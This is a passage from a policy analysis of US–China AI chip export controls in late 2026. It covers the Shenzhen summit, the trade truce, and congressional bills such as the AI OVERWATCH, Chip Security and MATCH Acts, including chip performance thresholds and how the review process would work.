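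Washington wanted China to buy more farm goods, ease its limits on rare earths and free the two detained Americans. It had already acted on chips and made no public request about them. Beijing's complaint suggests that China wanted the rule softened or withdrawn, though no report says that Xi asked for this at the meeting. Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS told Ganglani that the argument had moved from tariffs to American export controls on semiconductors and Chinese ones on rare earths. He thought the main issue was what it would take to extend the truce past January.

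Trump's cabinet disagreed about chips as he left for Asia. Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in the month, according to a CNN report summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* described the division as over how to deal with American chips reaching China. The reported quarrel was therefore about how hard to police sales abroad, rather than whether to offer Xi anything better than the H200. It still weakened Trump's position, since Xi could reasonably wonder whether the new rule would outlast the scandal.

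Trump and Xi made no decision on chips. Their Shenzhen talks, which included a three-way session with Russia's Vladimir Putin, produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*. China's foreign ministry said the two sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had used since May, but gave no details or dates.

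BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is more hopeful, reporting that the leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and to maintain the truce. The Reuters story that AsiaOne carried two days later doesn't mention guardrails. On AI, it reports only that Trump said they had talked about it. Unless one of the governments publishes a text, it is safer to assume that they agreed on a goal at most.

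Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought China had done better than this suggests. She told Reuters that it had secured more "strategic space", including an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States had gained nothing. That is an odd description of 19 November, because the embargo tightened that day. It makes more sense as a judgement on the whole year, in which Trump opened the way to H200 sales and got no public concession from Xi in return.

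### What became of the truce

Trump and Xi left Shenzhen without extending the truce again, so it still expires on 10 January 2027. AsiaOne reports that an extension was not expected until their next meeting, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Kennedy thought they might negotiate up to the deadline.

The truce survived a new American chip control, the sort of step Triolo thought it was supposed to prevent. Beijing vowed to retaliate against such curbs, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. He may value the truce more than rented chips, or he may be saving his response for Miami. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step", which lets it hold back purchases or rare earths if Washington hardens its position. Rare-earth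 shipments were still far below their level before the trade war worsened in 2025.

So far, the November rule is modest evidence against the argument that chip controls rule out a stable trade relationship. But the test has been short, and the rule's hardest deadline comes in February, five weeks after the truce expires, when data-centre operators with large Chinese customers must have licences. BIS is free to grant or refuse these licences, so Trump will be able to offer Xi a concession on chips in Miami or in January without selling China any.

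The rules for direct sales appear to have stayed the same into early December, so Nvidia could probably use its existing licences to resume the H200 shipments it halted in November, if Beijing let the chips in.

### Did the letter make a difference?

Tokuda and her co-signers asked Trump not to make concessions on advanced chips, and he announced none. He probably wouldn't have announced any without the letter either, since he had said in November 2025 that the United States would keep its most advanced chips for itself. Greer's "crown jewels" remark sounds a little like the letter, but it fits that older policy just as well, and Greer is not known to have mentioned the letter.

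Trump also had little to concede except some form of Blackwell, because Beijing was not interested in the H200. There is no public sign that Xi asked for a Blackwell chip in September.

The outcome would therefore tell us little about the letter's influence even if Trump had read it closely. If there was a nine-in-ten chance that he would leave Blackwell out of the talks without hearing from Tokuda, then even a letter certain to persuade him had only a one-in-ten chance of making the difference. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, but giving the letter much credit requires arguing that Trump was close to offering Blackwell that week. The letter's release only the day before the main talks makes its influence even harder to argue for.

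Others pressing for the same thing were also better placed to influence Trump. Moolenaar is a committee chairman from Trump's own party, and Schumer leads the Democrats in the Senate, where a president needs votes for much of what he wants. If Congress affected Trump's thinking, it was probably through combined pressure from both parties, and the letter from Tokuda and her co-signers was a small, late part of that pressure.

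The letter is even less likely to have caused the tightening in November. The administration was already considering it more than three weeks before Tokuda's office released the letter, and the Nvidia scandal then probably made it more urgent.

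## What would Congress write into law?

Tokuda and her co-signers could only ask Trump to hold back AI chips, but Congress can require it by law. In July 2026 senior senators agreed to add three measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check where their chips are and report any that are diverted. The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. None had become law by early December.

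### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first version on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump approved H200 sales. He wanted Congress to review chip exports to adversaries much as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version on 30 April 2026 with two more senators from each party.

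The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would divide data-centre chips into two classes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to refuse every licence to send a "restricted" chip to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. It could license other "covered" chips, but only after notifying Congress and waiting.

A chip is restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000 or more, the same ceiling that BIS set in January. For chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, the ceiling drops to 4,800, and it is lower still for new chips that fit a lot of computing power into a small area. Applied to the chips in this dispute, the definitions give these results:

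| Chip | TPP | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | Covered | Fast memory |
| H200 | 15,800 | Covered | On sale before 2026 and under 21,000 |
| B30A (as reported) | 30,000 | Restricted | Over 21,000, and new |
| B200 | 36,000 | Restricted | Over 21,000 |
| A new chip for China | 5,000 | Restricted | New and over 4,800 |

The lower ceiling for new chips is the biggest departure from current policy. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just under American limits, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20, and it could try again under the January rule. A B200 cut to half its processing power, as Trump once suggested, would have a TPP of 18,000 and meet that rule's TPP limit. Under the Act, Nvidia would have to cut the B200's processing power by 87%, to less than a third of the H200's. The best American chip that China could buy would still be one designed before 2026.

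This would weaken Nvidia's position in China more each year. Huawei's 910C already has a TPP of about 13,600, so any new chip Nvidia could offer would be much weaker than one Chinese companies can buy at home. That strengthens the argument that controls give Huawei a protected market, though Nvidia could keep offering the H200.

The Act excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Chinese internet companies have ordered millions of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. If Nvidia markets these cards only for workstations, the Act may not cover them, regardless of how the buyers use them.

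### How Congress would review a sale

BIS would have to send any proposed licence for a covered chip, such as the H200, to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees at least 30 days before approving it. The committees would learn the buyer's identity, how many chips it wanted and what conditions it had accepted. The wait would double to 60 days for proposed licences sent between 10 July and 7 September, a period that includes Congress's summer break.

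BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm national security or reduce the supply of chips to American users, and that the buyer had never supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations and would not do so. Where a country's law requires companies to help its security services, as China's does, BIS would have to explain how the licence conditions address that requirement.

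Another certification would be difficult to give honestly for any large sale. BIS would have to state that the sale "will not adversely impact" America's advantage over the buyer's country in installed processing power. Suppose the United States has five times China's compute, or 14 million H100-equivalents against 2.8 million. A sale of 75,000 H200s, the most that each approved Chinese company could buy under the 2026 licences, would reduce the ratio from 5.0 to about 4.9. A strict reading of the condition would rule out the sale. Officials who favoured it would presumably say that such a small change was not "adverse", and the sponsors set no threshold for what counts as adverse.

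The House version would explicitly let Congress stop a sale. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would bar BIS from issuing the licence if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, compared this with the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

That comparison also shows how weak the power is. The President can veto a joint resolution like a bill, and he has ten days, excluding Sundays, to decide. Congress would have to debate and pass the resolution in less than three weeks to leave any time for an override. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. The bill that Tokuda cosponsored in 2025 would instead have blocked every sale until Congress approved it.

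So review would mainly give members information and time to object. Currently, BIS can approve a sale confidentially, and only a few members have a right to ask for the application. With review, senators would have learned of the H200 licences and the government's reasons a month before Chinese companies got the licences.

### Existing H200 licences and the 18 months

The April text would also have immediate effects, which its sponsors have publicised less. It would cancel every existing licence to send covered chips to China, including those for the H200. BIS would then have to refuse new applications within one business day until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Among other things, the strategy would have to address whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, which is the central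 factual dispute about selling them. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the secretary could control how long the freeze lasted.

Senators may have softened the provision on cancelling licences. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, summarises the July version without mentioning it. The summary presents the Act as writing Trump's own January rule into law, and cancelling every licence granted under that rule would seem to contradict that aim.

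The July version also cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a press item that Banks's office reposted. In the April text the ban had no end date, but BIS could not alter the chip thresholds until two years after the strategy reached Congress. If the 18 months replaced that waiting period, the ban would continue afterwards until BIS loosened it. But Banks's office says that the Act extends Trump's policy "for 18 months", which could also mean that the ban then expires.

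### If a President wanted to license the B30A

Suppose the Act becomes law at the end of December 2026, and the following spring the President promises Xi 100,000 B30As, Nvidia's cut-down Blackwell chips.

Nvidia would apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS would check the chip's TPP, which must be under 4,800 for a new chip. This chip's TPP is about 30,000, and even its lower score on 8-bit numbers is over the limit.

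BIS would then have to refuse. A department that disagreed would gain nothing by appealing to the President, because the law would leave nobody any discretion and Mast's version contains no presidential waiver. Nvidia also could not get around the refusal by selling to a Chinese company's branch in Singapore, because the ban is based on the buyer's ultimate parent company.

The President's next option would be to have BIS raise the threshold. If the 18 months run from the strategy, and Commerce delivers it at the end of January 2027, BIS could not raise the threshold until the end of July 2028. It would have to find that the change would not harm national security, update the strategy and consult the two committees for at least 30 days. The interagency Operating Committee would also have to approve the change by majority vote. A determined President could probably get that vote, because he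 appoints the heads of the departments that sit on the committee.

With a higher threshold in force at the end of August 2028, the B30A would become an ordinary covered chip. BIS could then send Congress its certifications before 7 September, which would make the wait 60 days, so the first licence could come at the end of October. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he could still keep the promise he made in spring 2027, but only just, and the chip would be several years out of date.

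If the ban expires after 18 months instead, he could act a little sooner. He could also ask Congress to amend the Act, or tell BIS to issue the licence in violation of it. As with ECRA, it is unclear who could sue to stop him. But Nvidia would have to consider whether a later administration would treat the licence as valid, and with so many other customers, it might not take the risk.

### Does the text cover remote access?

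The Senate's NDAA text covers remote access only indirectly. According to Banks's office, before licensing a less advanced chip, Commerce would have to certify that the export would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties". That condition applies to chips sent to countries of concern, so it wouldn't stop a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese parent from buying Blackwells and renting them to a developer in Beijing.

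Only the November Commerce rule limits such rentals, and BIS can license them case by case or withdraw the rule. A President barred from exporting the B30A to China could therefore still let Chinese companies rent thousands of them abroad. If Congress passes the Act without a provision on renting, the President could no longer offer chip exports as a concession but would still control rentals, which are less visible and supply more of China's compute.

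### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Chip Security Act to deal with smuggling. Exporters would have 180 days to add location verification to their chips, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. They would have to tell Commerce if a chip turned up outside the location named in its licence, or if someone diverted or tampered with it. Stronger protections would follow in stages.

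One way to verify a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai. A slow answer proves less, because the network may be busy, but an inspector would have reason to check a chip that always answers slowly or stops answering.

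A location check would have helped the investigators of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the November scandal. But it does not show who is using a chip over the internet, and it would be hard to add to chips that smugglers have already taken to China.

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed a more cautious approach in the House. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would begin with a study in which Commerce, other departments and the public identify mechanisms that work reliably. This would lower the risk of requiring a technology that fails, but it would give smugglers more time before the checks began.

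The industry opposes even this kind of monitoring. On 3 September 2026, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the NDAA. According to Roll Call, they argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology does harm by reinforcing a belief abroad that American products "cannot be trusted". The big AI companies lobbied against the bills, with the notable exception of Anthropic.

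The worry has some basis. Chinese officials have cited security fears as a reason to avoid the H20 and the H200, and a tracking law would give them a stronger reason. But Beijing discouraged purchases without any such law, and supporters of strict controls would hardly mind if China bought less. Customers in places such as India or the Gulf are a harder case, because they might prefer a supplier that can't tell where its chips are. A check that only measures distance should worry them less than a mechanism that lets someone switch the chip off, so the strength of the objection depends a good deal on which "stronger protections" Commerce later requires.

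### The MATCH Act and the Dutch

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the MATCH Act with Republican Jim Risch of Idaho and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim. According to Roll Call, the bill would have the Commerce and State Departments first work with allied governments to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversary countries. If an ally did not adopt matching controls, the United States would apply its own to that ally's companies. It can do this because foreign machines often contain American parts or rely on American technology.

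The main target is deep ultraviolet lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML supplies these machines. China already can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and SMIC makes Huawei's chips with the older deep ultraviolet ones. Cutting off new deep ultraviolet machines would limit how far China could expand production, but China would keep the ones already in its factories.

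The Dutch government has objected to the bill on ASML's behalf, and the American industry groups argued in their September letter that the bill would damage diplomacy. The Dutch complaint is reasonable, because Washington would decide what a Dutch company may sell and that company would lose the revenue. If Washington uses the threat often, foreign manufacturers will also have a reason to replace their American parts, which would gradually weaken the threat.

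Supporters can reply that unless allies adopt matching controls, American toolmakers lose sales to foreign rivals while China still gets its machines. The bill also starts with negotiation, so an ally that agrees keeps control of its own licences. The case for matching controls is strongest for machines that only a few companies can make, since China could not easily find another supplier. For more common equipment, allied companies would lose sales, and Chinese toolmakers might pick up the orders.

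### From committee to December

All three measures had support from both parties well before the Nvidia scandal. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 and advanced versions of the other two. The House Armed Services Committee approved the defence bill by 44 to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the Senate committee followed later that month by 18 to 9. In late June, Mast and Huizenga offered their chip measures as amendments to the House bill.

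By 14 July, Senate negotiators had put the three acts into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill agree to add together. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had accepted them. On the same day, Senate Democrats, including some of the strongest supporters of the chip controls, helped to delay the NDAA by voting against starting debate on it. They opposed its cost and the war with Iran.

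*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a House bill that had passed the full chamber by mid-October with a Senate bill that had only come out of committee. By then the Senate had put the matter off until after the November elections. The votes Schumer called for during Xi's visit in September therefore could not have bound Trump in time for the summit.

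The scandal renewed attention to the bills. On 1 December the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China interviewed Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier. Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which has jurisdiction over export controls. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) said his testimony had given the bills new life.

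A temporary ban on Blackwell sales fits Huang's principle that America should get the most advanced chips first. The Act's low ceiling for new chips is harder to reconcile with his wish to keep China's AI on American technology, because it would leave Nvidia offering China an ageing product.

The Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, gave his consent on 3 December, the day Huang testified. Banks's bill had gone to Scott's committee in April, and negotiators seldom keep a provision in the NDAA if the chairman of the committee responsible for the subject opposes it.

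That removed an obstacle in the Senate, but both houses must still approve the same final text of the measures before it goes to Trump. They have until 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends and all unfinished bills expire.

The same kind of measure failed at this stage a year earlier. Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate as part of the previous NDAA. Negotiators then dropped it from the final text, according to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). They released that text on 7 December 2025, and Trump approved H200 sales to China the next day. BIS later put a similar preference into the January rule, but that is a regulation, which BIS can change.

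### Would Trump sign it?

Trump's position on the three acts is unclear. The administration had not stated one publicly by mid-July, and when Schumer promoted the bills in September, the White House defended its record on export controls without saying whether it would accept new ones. Banks has made it easier for Trump to agree by presenting the AI OVERWATCH Act as support for "President Trump's policy". That description is fair for Blackwell chips, which BIS already refuses to license. However, the Act would replace a policy that Trump can end at any time with a ban that he could not end himself.

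Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent voiced the clearest opposition from inside the administration in November, when he said the government had all the rules it needed and only had to enforce them. That is a good point about smuggling, which is already illegal, but inspectors still need to know where chips are, and the Chip Security Act would give them that information. Enforcing the rules also wouldn't satisfy the sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act, who want to stop a President from changing them. BIS loosened the rules in January and tightened them in November, so Congress has some reason to doubt they will last.

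Beijing objects for different reasons. In a statement earlier in 2026, it said that these and similar measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order", Roll Call reports. The bills would hurt China, and it can retaliate by withholding rare earths from the United States. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump might have to sign the NDAA only days before.

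A ban in law would also stop Trump from offering Xi Blackwell chips in those negotiations in exchange for magnets or soybean purchases. Trump might dislike losing the option, but Xi would gain less by pressing for chips that Trump had no power to give.

Some conservatives would rather keep chip controls out of the defence bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for an NDAA without them in a November column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), arguing that this would protect American technology without harming the chip industry. A fair procedural objection is that few members will vote on the chip provisions for their own sake in a bill that authorises more than a trillion dollars of defence spending. But the committees had considered these measures for months, and the unanimous vote in March suggests that at least the Chip Security Act could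 pass by itself if leaders gave it time.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the defence bill almost regardless of what was in it, because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. West is probably right, but Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.

A veto may be less likely than a quiet deletion like the one in 2025. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. He expected a bargain in which Trump keeps Huang at Nvidia and Congress gets more control over chip exports. Advocates tend to be hopeful about their own causes, and "a couple" need not include the AI OVERWATCH Act. Negotiators could keep the location checks and the pressure on allies, drop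 the ban on Blackwell, and still say they had acted on chips. That would leave the President with the decision that Tokuda's letter was about.
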